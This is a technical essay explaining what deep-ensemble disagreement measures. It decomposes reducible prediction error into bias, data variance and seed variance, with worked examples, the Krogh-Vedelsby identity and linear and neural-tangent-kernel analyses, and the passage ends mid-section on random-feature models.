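# What Deep Ensemble Disagreement Measures: Ensemble Spread and the Parts of Reducible Prediction Error

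## Deep ensembles and the sources of prediction error

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that share one design and one training dataset and differ only in their random seed. The seed stands for the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Users average the members' predictions, which is usually more accurate than using a single network, and also look at how far the members disagree. Many researchers and engineers report this disagreement, called the ensemble spread, as the model's epistemic uncertainty, which is its uncertainty about how outcomes depend on the input, as opposed to the randomness of the outcomes themselves. Whether that label is accurate depends on what causes the prediction errors.

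### What can make one prediction wrong

Suppose we train a network on a few thousand past sales to predict a flat's sale price from its floor area, age and district. It predicts 281,000 euros for one flat, which then sells for 315,000.

A network that predicts a flat's price from its area, age and district can be wrong for four reasons. First, flats that match on all three sell for different prices, perhaps because a buyer liked the view, and no method that receives only those facts can predict the difference. Second, the training sample may be unrepresentative. If the sales register happened to contain a run of forced sales in one district, most networks trained on it would predict too low there, and another few thousand sales from the same market would have led to a different prediction. Third, the random seed affects the result, since training on the same sales from different starting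 weights produces a somewhat different function. Fourth, the method may err systematically. If prices jump beside a new metro station but the training procedure favours smooth functions, nearly every network will predict too low near the station, whatever its sample and seed.

The effect of the view on the flat's price is noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution of prices given area, age and district. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss and epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may give each answer 50%, just as for the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary. What counts as noise also depends on the inputs.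 Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, photographs of the view would make part of the noise in the flat's price predictable.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true distribution of outcomes given the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman include two gaps in it. The first is between the best possible predictor and the best one in the chosen family of models, and the second is between that best member of the family and the trained network. They also equate epistemic uncertainty with reducible uncertainty, which Young (2026) disputes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

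Reducible error is the expected error of a prediction beyond that of the best possible prediction from the same input. It is a number, which makes it more concrete than epistemic uncertainty, a description of a state of knowledge. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true distribution and so can compute the reducible error and compare the ensemble's spread with it.

### Noise, bias and variance

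For squared error, the best possible prediction is the mean outcome given the input, m(x) = E[y | x]. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, worked out what follows for a trained network. Let f(x) be its prediction. The miss y − f(x) is the sum of y − m(x) and m(x) − f(x). Square this sum and average over outcomes, and the cross term drops out, because outcomes deviate from their own mean by zero on average:

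E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y | x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

The first term is the noise, which does not depend on the network. The second is the reducible error of this network at this input.

But f came out of one training run on one sample, and a good or bad result may be luck. Geman and colleagues therefore averaged over all the training sets of the same size that the same source could have produced. Write f̄(x) for the average prediction over those training sets. The same algebra, applied a second time, gives the classical decomposition:

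expected squared error = Var(y | x) + (f̄(x) − m(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²]

In words, this is noise plus squared bias plus variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Suppose, in thousands of euros, that the flat's true mean price is 300 and sale prices scatter around it with a standard deviation of 20, so the noise is 400. If the average prediction is 290, the squared bias is 100. If single predictions scatter around 290 with a standard deviation of 15, the variance is 225. The expected squared error is then 725, of which the 325 from squared bias and variance is reducible.

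A small variance does not guarantee a small error. A procedure that ignored its data and predicted 290 for every flat in the city would have zero variance but a large bias for most flats.

The 1992 formula treats only the training set as random. Neural network training is also random, and *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) includes this randomness in the decomposition as a second random variable. The average prediction f̄(x) is then taken over all training sets and all seeds. Bias is the gap between this average and the expected target at x, and variance comes from both the dataset and the seed.

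The decomposition into noise, squared bias and variance is specific to squared error. Neal and colleagues point out that common classification losses, such as cross-entropy or the error rate, have no equally clean version. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, uses a more general decomposition that holds for a broad class of losses on predicted probabilities. It still separates noise, bias and variance, but it replaces the squared distance with a divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the mean prediction with a matching kind of average.

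### How to train a deep ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; presented at NeurIPS 2017) proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which place a probability distribution over the weights and must approximate how the data change it. Practitioners had long averaged neural networks to improve accuracy. The paper's contribution was to study these averages as a source of uncertainty estimates, and the method requires little beyond ordinary training.

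Each network outputs a probability distribution instead of a bare answer, and it trains under a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier already qualifies. For regression the network gets two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimizes

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

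Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithmic term of the loss, so it lowers the total loss only at inputs where errors are large.

The user then trains M such networks independently, with M = 5 as the recommended default. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the entire dataset in its own random order. The original recipe also included an optional step, adversarial training, which adds examples altered slightly to make them harder to predict. Later descriptions tend to omit this step. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes a deep ensemble as several models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds.

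An older way to make ensemble members differ is the bootstrap, which trains each member on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the original data and equally large. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made performance worse in their experiments, while random starting weights and shuffling gave good results on their own, so they trained every member on the entire dataset. The members therefore differ only in their random seed, and any disagreement between them comes from that seed.

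A deep ensemble predicts by averaging its members' probabilities. In regression this produces a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. On ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, the top prediction was wrong for 22.2% of images with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The scores for the predicted probabilities also improved.

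In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard in the field, but caution that their lead over single networks narrows once those networks are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that one larger network can match an ensemble's gains in uncertainty estimation and robustness. Both findings concern how well the averaged prediction performs, which is a separate question from what the members' disagreement measures.

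### Two formulas for the spread

In regression, the spread at an input x is the variance of the members' means:

spread(x) = (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

Here μₘ is the mean that member m predicts and μ̄ is the average of those means. The total variance of the combined prediction equals this spread plus the average of the members' predicted variances. Practitioners usually report the average predicted variance as noise and the spread as epistemic uncertainty. If five networks price the flat at 269, 275, 281, 287 and 293 thousand euros, their mean is 281 and the spread is 72, so the standard deviation is about 8.5 thousand euros.

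Classification calls for another measure, and the usual one is based on entropy, written H, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With pₘ for the class probabilities of member m and p̄ for their average,

spread(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ(x))

If one of two ensemble members gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, the average is 50/50. The average has an entropy of 1 bit and each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the spread is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both members instead predict 50/50, the average is the same, but each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the spread is zero. The formula counts all the uncertainty in this second case as noise, because both members give the two classes equal probability.

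Some authors prefer variance for classification as well. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of deep ensembles for forecasting El Niño, computes the variance of each class's probability across members and adds up these variances over the classes.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) presents both splits, by entropy and by variance, with averages taken over a probability distribution of network weights given the data. The entropy difference is then the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is the average amount by which knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. In a deep ensemble, M trained networks replace the draws from that distribution. The calculation is the same, but its interpretation is less secure because networks that differ only in their seed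 may vary less than the functions consistent with the data.

### Low spread as a sign of knowledge

Neither formula involves the true outcome, so users can compute the spread for any new input, even before the outcome is known. In active learning, where labels are expensive, an algorithm selects the inputs with the highest spread for labelling because more data should help most there. Other systems defer to a human when the spread is high, or flag the prediction as unreliable because the input may be unlike anything in the training data.

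All of these uses treat a low spread as a sign that the model has learned enough to predict well, but the evidence in the original paper supports a narrower claim. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensembles on unfamiliar classes, they mostly measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes noise with disagreement. They also tested the spread alone on a regression problem with 20 training points. The variance among five networks that each predicted only a single value was a worse guide to uncertainty than a variance that a network had learned to predict.

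In one illustration of the difficulty, they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members disagreed most on letters that looked unlike any digit, as one would hope, and agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so the members were making the same mistake when they agreed on I.

Applied work supports the same conclusion. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), which studies networks for graph data, found that ensemble members agreed closely even on shifted inputs, where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

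The five networks' price predictions for the flat are all within 12,000 euros of their mean of 281,000. If the best possible prediction is 300,000, the mean is 19,000 too low, but a user can't tell this from the five predictions. The shortfall could come from the forced sales in the register, from the procedure that smooths over the effect of the metro station, or from both. A user who takes the low spread as a sign that the mean is close to the best possible prediction needs to know which of these errors can make the networks disagree, and how large the others are.

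## Which parts of the error the spread contains

A network's prediction at a given input depends on its training dataset D and its seed s, so we can write it as f(D, s). The members of a deep ensemble share D and differ in s. To work out which errors their disagreement reflects, we have to imagine other datasets of the same size drawn from the same source, with networks trained on each.

### Two datasets and two seeds

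Suppose that the best possible prediction at some input is 10, that the source could have produced only two datasets, A and B, and that only two seeds exist. The four combinations are equally likely, and the trained networks predict:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Dataset B | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Average over datasets | 6.5 | 9.5 | 8 |

The predictions miss the target by 4, 2, 3 and 1, so the average squared error is (16 + 4 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 7.5. All of it is reducible, because the target is the best possible prediction and not a noisy outcome. The four predictions average 8, which gives a squared bias of 4. The remaining 3.5 is the variance of the predictions around 8.

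In the ensemble trained on A, the networks predict 6 and 8. Each prediction is 1 away from their mean of 7, so the spread, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. In the ensemble trained on B, the networks predict 7 and 11. Each prediction is 2 away from their mean of 9, so the spread is 4. The expected spread over the two datasets is therefore 2.5. The visible share is the expected spread divided by the average reducible error of the members, so the share here is 2.5 / 7.5, or a third.

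### Seed variance and data variance

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the variance of 3.5 in two:

Var(f) = E_D[Var_s(f | D)] + Var_D(E_s[f | D])

The first term, the seed variance, is the variance across seeds for a fixed dataset, averaged over datasets. The second term, the data variance, is the variance across datasets of the prediction averaged over seeds. In the example, the seed variance is the average of 1 and 4, which is 2.5, and the data variance is the variance of 7 and 9, which is 1.

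The proof uses the same squaring step that separated bias from variance. Here the two terms are the prediction minus the mean for its own dataset, and that mean minus the overall mean.

With very many members, an ensemble's spread is the variance across seeds for its one dataset. The average of that over datasets is the seed variance, so the complete account is

expected reducible error = squared bias + data variance + seed variance

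7.5 = 4 + 1 + 2.5

and the expected spread equals the last term alone. Squared bias and data variance depend only on where the seed averages lie, at 7 for A and 9 for B. Anything that moves all the networks trained on one dataset by the same amount changes these averages and leaves the disagreement untouched. If both networks trained on A predicted 3 more than they do, they would stand at 9 and 11 and their average squared error would fall from 10 to 1, but the spread would still be 1. Jiménez and colleagues apply the same law to deep ensembles and conclude that the data variance is entirely absent from the spread.

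### The interaction of seed and dataset

Seed variance is not all due to the seed on its own. Switching from seed 1 to seed 2 raises the prediction by 2 on dataset A but by 4 on dataset B, so the effect of the seed depends on the data. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, separate this joint effect from the effects of either source alone. With two sources of randomness their split has three terms:

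- seed-only variance, Var_s(E_D[f | s]), which is the variance of the seeds' averages over datasets, 6.5 and 9.5, or 2.25
- data-only variance, Var_D(E_s[f | D]), which is the data variance from before, or 1
- interaction variance, which is whatever the total contains beyond these two, or 3.5 − 2.25 − 1 = 0.25.

We can trace the interaction to single predictions by writing each one as a sum of four parts:

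f(D, s) = μ + b(D) + a(s) + c(D, s)

Here μ is the overall mean of 8, b(D) is −1 for A and +1 for B, and a(s) is −1.5 for seed 1 and +1.5 for seed 2. The term c(D, s) is the network's prediction minus the sum of these three terms. For A with seed 1, the sum is 5.5 and the network predicts 6, so c is +0.5. It is −0.5 for A with seed 2, −0.5 for B with seed 1 and +0.5 for B with seed 2. The interaction variance is the mean of c², which is 0.25.

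Within one ensemble, every member shares μ and b(D). Subtracting the ensemble's own mean removes both and leaves a(s) + c(D, s). Square this and average over seeds and datasets, and because a and c are uncorrelated,

expected spread = seed-only variance + interaction variance

2.5 = 2.25 + 0.25

The interaction c is small in the example, but it is the only reason the spread depends on the dataset. If c were zero everywhere, the deviations within an ensemble would be a(s) for every dataset, and the spread at a given input would be the same for every sample the user might have drawn. The spreads of 1 on A and 4 on B differ only because of c. For the flat in the previous section, the networks may predict very different prices if the sales register has almost no sales in the flat's district, but similar prices if an equally long register has many sales there. That difference in spread would also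 come from the interaction.

The law of total variance by itself hides the interaction inside one of its two terms, and the order of conditioning determines which one. Above, we fixed the dataset and varied the seed. Fixing the seed and varying the dataset is just as valid:

Var(f) = Var_s(E_D[f | s]) + E_s[Var_D(f | s)]

3.5 = 2.25 + 1.25

Now the seed accounts for 2.25 instead of 2.5, and the dataset for 1.25 instead of 1. Neal and colleagues used the dataset-first order and described its terms as variance due to sampling and variance due to optimization. Adlam and Pennington object that these descriptions can mislead. In the simplified networks they analysed, the interaction grows without limit at a certain network width, and this growth counts as optimization variance under one order and sampling variance under the other. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, found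 the same problem in a two-layer linear network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Over part of the range they studied, the starting weights dominated the variance under one order and the training samples dominated under another.

Both papers therefore prefer the symmetric split. Adlam and Pennington proved that it is the only split that treats all sources alike and makes the variance explained by any group of sources equal to the sum of the terms that involve only that group.

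The networks in a deep ensemble are trained on one dataset, which fixes D and varies s, so the seed variance from the first order of conditioning is the right quantity to compare with the spread. This variance is not error due to the seed alone, and it may change with the dataset.

Noise in a new outcome is irreducible, but noise in the training labels distorts the learned function and so adds to the reducible error. Both papers split the dataset further into its inputs and its label noise. In both models, label noise contributes nothing by itself. It contributes one part jointly with the sampled inputs and another jointly with the inputs and the starting weights. Only the second part involves the starting weights and can therefore make members disagree, so the ensemble spread includes only some of the error caused by noisy labels.

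### What holds for a single dataset

The results so far are averages over datasets, and a user has one. A stronger identity applies to any single ensemble. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it with a few lines of algebra. Let the members predict f₁ to f_M with mean f̄, and let t be the target. Each member's error is

fₘ − t = (fₘ − f̄) + (f̄ − t)

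Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − t) times the average of fₘ − f̄, which is zero by the definition of a mean. What remains is

(1/M) Σ (fₘ − t)² = (f̄ − t)² + (1/M) Σ (fₘ − f̄)²

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the spread. This identity holds regardless of how the members came to differ, how many there are, or whether the model family can represent the truth.

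With dataset A, the members predict 6 and 8, so the spread is 1. Their average squared error is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10, and the ensemble mean of 7 has a squared error of 9, so the identity gives 10 = 9 + 1. With dataset B, it gives 5 = 1 + 4. The spread is therefore 10% of the members' average error with A and 80% with B, and A has the smaller spread but the larger error. Someone who holds only one of the datasets cannot tell which case applies, because the predictions do not reveal the true value of 10.

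If t is the best possible prediction, both errors in the identity are reducible errors. If t is a noisy outcome, the noise adds the same amount to both errors on average and leaves the spread unchanged. A labelled test set can therefore show how much lower the ensemble mean's error is than the average member's, but this difference equals the average spread, so it gives no new information about the error that remains.

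The spread cannot exceed the members' average reducible error, because the difference between them is the squared distance from the ensemble mean to the best possible prediction. The two are equal only when the ensemble mean is exactly right. Krogh and Vedelsby, who called the spread the ambiguity, stated that it is a lower bound on the error and warned that low ambiguity does not imply low error. For the flat, the five networks' predictions have a mean of 281 and a spread of 72, and the best possible prediction is 300. Their average reducible error is 19² + 72 = 433, of which the spread makes up about 17%. If the best possible prediction were 281, the spread would still be 72 but would make up all of the reducible error.

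Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates such as the spread as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is sound for a member picked at random, but not for the averaged prediction, which is the one people use. On dataset B, the spread is 4 and the averaged prediction's squared error is 1, so the spread is not a lower bound on that error. It is not an upper bound either, because on dataset A the spread is 1 and the error is 9.

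Rearranging the identity shows that the spread equals the members' average squared error minus the squared error of their mean prediction. The spread is therefore the amount of squared error that averaging removes. Reporting it as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction means reporting error that the averaged prediction no longer has.

The bound does support a common use of ensembles, which is choosing which inputs to label. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to learn a square wave, adding one labeled example at a time. Each time, they chose the input with the largest spread from 800 random inputs. The networks generalized better than networks trained on randomly chosen examples. A large spread guarantees a large average error among the members, but another label may not be the best remedy, because training more seeds and averaging them removes the same error without new data. The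 bound doesn't support accepting predictions when the spread is low.

Krogh and Vedelsby wanted ensemble members to disagree, so in another square-wave experiment they withheld a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each network. The identity held, as it must, but those networks also differed in their data, so their spread contained some variation due to the training sample. The spread of a deep ensemble lacks that variation because its members all train on the same data.

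### How averaging changes the error

To find the expected error of an averaged prediction, return to the sum of four parts. Averaging M members with independent seeds leaves μ and b(D) as they were, because every member has the same values. The seed-dependent part, a(s) + c(D, s), becomes an average of M independent terms for a given dataset, and its variance falls by a factor of M. Hence

expected error of the average = squared bias + data variance + seed variance / M

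Adlam and Pennington extend this result to averaging over datasets as well as seeds. Averaging one network for each combination of k_s seeds and k_D independent datasets divides the seed-only variance by k_s, the data-only variance by k_D and the interaction by k_s × k_D, and leaves the bias unchanged. A deep ensemble uses one dataset, so k_D = 1. Lin and Dobriban describe the seed-only and interaction terms together as the variance that ensembling can eliminate, and the variance from the samples as what remains.

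In the running example, if we draw each member's seed at random and allow repeats, the expected values are:

| Members | Error of the averaged prediction | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| No limit | 5 | 2.5 |

With more seeds, the error falls towards 5, the sum of squared bias and data variance, but cannot go below it. The spread grows towards 2.5. The error and spread in each row add up to 7.5, as the Krogh-Vedelsby identity requires.

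A researcher with a single dataset who treats the gap between the ensemble mean and the truth as bias will thus overstate the bias. In the example, the squared gap averages 5, while the true squared bias is 4. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles of Classifiers*, proved that, for a large class of losses, estimates from one dataset overstate bias and understate variance by the same amount, the data variance.

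The last column of the table also shows why small ensembles need a correction. Members lie closer to their own mean than to the mean over all possible seeds, so their spread comes out too low. The identity gives the size of the shortfall if we let t be the mean over all seeds. The left side is then, on average, the variance v across seeds for that dataset. On the right, the ensemble mean's squared distance from t averages v / M. The expected spread must therefore be v − v / M, or

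expected spread of M members = v × (M − 1) / M

Multiplying the measured spread by M / (M − 1) corrects this. The factor is 2 for two networks, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten. For the flat, the correction turns 72 into 90. Dividing 90 by the five members gives 18, an estimate of the seed variance left in the averaged prediction, or a standard deviation of about 4.2 thousand euros. The seed's contribution to the averaged prediction's error is therefore much smaller than the spread, while the contribution from bias and the sample may be of any size.

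The corrected spread is right on average over many ensembles, but in a single ensemble it can exceed the members' average squared error, which the uncorrected spread never does. For example, if two members predict 9 and 11 and the target is 10, their average squared error and uncorrected spread are both 1, but the corrected spread is 2. The corrected spread is also noisy in small ensembles. If members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the corrected spread of five members has a standard deviation of about 70% of its mean.

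### Log loss and classification

Classifiers usually train on log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the class that occurred. If the true class probabilities are p and the network predicts q, the reducible error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

This is the expected log loss beyond that of predicting p itself. A version of the Krogh-Vedelsby identity holds for it if the ensemble takes a geometric average of its members' probabilities. For each class, the ensemble averages the logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiates the result. It then divides by Z, the sum of these values over all classes, so that the final probabilities g add up to one. Averaging the members' raw scores before converting them into probabilities gives the same g.

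By construction, every class y satisfies

log g(y) = (1/M) Σ log qₘ(y) − log Z

so the members' average log loss exceeds the loss of g by −log Z whichever class occurs. This amount is never negative, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean and Z is therefore at most 1. It also equals the average divergence from g to the members, as one can check by averaging the equation over classes with weights g(y). Taking the expectation over the true probabilities p gives

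(1/M) Σ KL(p‖qₘ) = KL(p‖g) + (1/M) Σ KL(g‖qₘ)

As with squared error, the members' average reducible error equals the ensemble's error plus the spread. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the spread term the geometric spread. They describe it as the visible part of the members' reducible loss, and the ensemble's remaining loss as the invisible part.

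Most deep ensembles average the probabilities themselves, and the identity does not hold for that average. Suppose one member gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives 50% and 50%. Their geometric average is 75% and 25%, and its log loss is 0.16 bits lower than the members' average whichever class is right. The ordinary average is 70% and 30%. Its log loss is lower than the members' average by 0.06 bits if the first class is right and by 0.42 bits if the second is. The benefit of ordinary averaging therefore depends on which class is right, so no formula that uses only the predictions can calculate it.

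This also affects the claim that averaging leaves the bias unchanged. Gupta and colleagues proved that, under log loss, geometric averaging lowers the variance and preserves the bias, as ordinary averaging does under squared error. Ordinary averaging of the probabilities also lowers the variance under log loss, but it can raise or lower the bias. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled images, it lowered the bias and gave a lower overall loss than geometric averaging.

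The advantage of averaging probabilities comes from a minority of images. With ensembles of five on CIFAR-100, geometric averaging had the lower loss on almost 85% of the test images, but by only about 0.05, while averaging probabilities had the lower loss on the rest by about 0.42. A single member that gives the right class almost no probability pulls the geometric average for that class close to zero, whereas the ordinary average still benefits from the members that did better. An ordinary classifier ensemble, which averages probabilities, may therefore correct a little of what the decomposition counts as bias. For such ensembles, the split between seed variance that averaging removes and bias that it leaves unchanged is approximate.

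For the pair above, the entropy formula from the previous section gives a spread of 0.15 bits, close to the geometric spread of 0.16. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the two agree closely whenever the members' predictions are near one another, and both behaved similarly in their measurements. The gap is larger for members at 90/10 and 10/90, where the entropy spread is 0.53 bits and the geometric spread is 0.74. The correction for small ensembles also carries over approximately, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply it to all their measures of spread.

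The split by source also holds when the loss changes. Gupta and colleagues proved a law of total variance for log loss that uses geometric averages instead of ordinary ones, so seed variance and data variance still add up to the total. Jain and Bates derived a matching split for the entropy formula, with one term for seeds and one for resampled datasets. The deep ensemble's spread corresponds to the seed term.

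Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, showed that every loss with a suitable bias-variance decomposition has its own version of the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, with its own rule for combining members. They also proved that the error rate, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, has no such identity under any combination rule. Suppose two of three members vote for "cat" and one for "dog". If the picture shows a cat, one member is wrong and the majority is right. If it shows a dog, two members are wrong and so is the majority, so voting raises the error from the members' average of two thirds to 1. The disagreement is the same in both cases. It shows that at least one member is wrong, but not whether the majority is.

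## What sets the size of the spread in large networks

The expected spread of a deep ensemble equals the seed variance, and the size of that variance depends on how training works. A large network usually has more weights than there are training examples, so many different settings of its weights fit the data exactly, and the seed influences which of them a training run reaches. The same is true of a linear model with more weights than examples, and the spread of an ensemble of such models is easy to calculate by hand.

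### What gradient descent leaves undetermined

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), the true weights are (1, 5), and there is no noise. The training set holds one example, the input (1, 0) with label 1. Each seed gives starting weights (a, b) drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α. Gradient descent changes a weight only if that weight affects the training error. For every seed, it therefore moves the first weight from a to 1, which fits the data perfectly, and leaves the second at b, because x₂ is zero in the training example.

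At the query (1, 1), the trained model predicts 1 + b, while the right answer is 6. The expected squared error over seeds is

E[(b − 5)²] = 25 + α²

and the spread is the variance of b, which is α². The 25 comes from the true second weight, about which the data contain no information.

With α = 1, the spread is 1 out of an error of 26, so the visible share is about 4%. With α = 0.1 the share is 0.04%, and with α = 10 it is 80%. The larger share is not an improvement, because it comes from making each member worse. The mean of many members predicts 1 and misses by 5 in all three cases.

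Young proves the general result for linear models with more weights than examples. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. Training therefore never changes the part of the starting weights that is at right angles to every training input. Write Px for the part of the query x that lies in those untouched directions, which is the component that the data leave undetermined. If the starting weights are independent with standard deviation α, then

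spread(x) = α² ‖Px‖²

In the example, the undetermined part of (1, 1) is (0, 1), which has length 1, so the spread is α². The query (3, 0) has no undetermined part, and all the members predict it correctly.

The same reasoning gives the error. After training, the weights agree with the true weights w* in every direction that the training inputs span, so a member's miss depends only on the starting weights and w* in the remaining directions. Its expected square is

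(Px · w*)² + α² ‖Px‖²

The spread doesn't depend on the labels or the true weights. If the true second weight were 500 instead of 5, the error would be about 250,000 and the spread would still be α². The spread misses the first term of the error, which may be bias or data variance. If the source only produces inputs along the first axis, every sample leads to the same average prediction and the 25 is all bias. If other samples would have included the second axis, some of the 25 is data variance.

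Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, varying α by a factor of about 300. The median relative difference between measured and predicted spread was 1.9%.

### When the spread is a posterior variance

A Bayesian would start with a prior over the true weights, such as independent normal distributions with standard deviation τ. The single example then fixes the first weight at 1 and leaves the second as uncertain as before, so the posterior variance of the answer at (1, 1) is τ². For a general query x, the posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². The formula for the spread is the same with α in place of τ, so the spread is (α/τ)² times the posterior variance. It ranks queries correctly, but its size depends on α, a setting of the training procedure. In Young's experiment, the spread matched the posterior variance only where α equaled τ.

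If α = τ, the spread is useful because it equals the expected squared error of the ensemble mean. Averaged over problems drawn from the prior, that error is τ²‖Px‖², since the mean leaves out exactly the undetermined part of the true weights. The spread matches the error only on average over the prior. If α and τ are both 1, a true second weight of 5 is an extremely unlikely draw, and the spread of 1 is far below the actual error of 25.

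The example has no noise. For noisy labels, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows how to make each member of a linear ensemble an exact sample from the posterior. Each member gets its own random draw of weights from the prior and its own copy of the labels, with fresh noise added that has the same variance σ² as the real noise. It is then trained to minimize the squared error on those labels plus σ²/λ times the squared distance between its weights and its prior draw, where λ is the prior variance.

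Ordinary training differs from this recipe in every step. The members of a deep ensemble share one set of labels, and practitioners choose the scale of the starting weights to make training work well, regardless of their beliefs about the true function. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls each member's weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values. In the two-weight example, even slight weight decay would eventually shrink b to zero in every network. The spread would then be zero, but the error would still be about 25.

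Osband and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error. If an agent has not yet received any reward, the members of its ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. The members then agree, so the agent has no reason to explore. To prevent this, they add to each network its own random function, which training cannot change. Each network learns to cancel its function at the observed data, but the members still differ elsewhere. For nonlinear networks, the result is no longer an exact posterior.

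### What remains of the starting function in wide networks

Part of the linear analysis carries over to neural networks that are very wide, meaning that they have many units in each layer. With a standard way of scaling the weights, each weight in such a network moves very little during training, and the output depends almost linearly on these small movements. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to ask whether a deep ensemble approximates a posterior. Let f₀ be the function that the network computes before training, X the training inputs and y their labels. In the limit of infinite width, training on squared error produces

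f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The tangent kernel Θ describes how a training step that changes the output at one input changes it at another. In this limit Θ is the same for every seed. The trained network is thus its starting function f₀ plus a correction that makes it fit the labels. The correction cancels all of f₀ at the training inputs but generally only part of it elsewhere, and the remainder causes the spread. As in the linear case, the labels shift all members' predictions by the same amount, so they do not affect the disagreement.

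The spread would be a posterior variance if the starting functions varied across seeds according to the same kernel Θ that governs the correction. In an ordinary network they don't, because weights in every layer contribute to Θ, but the kernel that describes the variation of f₀ lacks the contribution of the layers before the last. Training only the last layer makes the two kernels equal, but it leaves all the earlier layers random. He et al. propose training every layer and adding a random, untrainable function that supplies the missing variation. In the infinite-width limit, this gives exact posterior samples for the prior that Θ defines, and they prove that its predictions are more conservative than those of a standard deep ensemble.

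At finite width, Θ also varies with the seed. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the spread into a part that comes from the starting function and parts that involve the random kernel. As networks widen, the starting-function part settles at a fixed value, while the kernel parts shrink in proportion to 1/width. Ensembles of 100 networks, linearized around their starting weights and trained on small sets of digits and photographs, followed this pattern. In a toy problem, the starting-function part grew with distance from the training points, while the part from the kernel alone depended on the angle to them. The spread therefore combines two signals that respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, and removing one of them sometimes improved the detection of such inputs.

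Whether the spread vanishes in very wide networks depends on the function each network computes before training. If that function is zero, the spread comes only from variation in the kernel, which disappears as the networks get wider.

### Random features and the infinitely wide model

Random-feature models isolate this vanishing part. They are two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The first layer turns each input into a list of random features determined by the seed. If the output weights start at zero, the model's output is zero for every input before training, so no random starting function carries over into the trained predictions.

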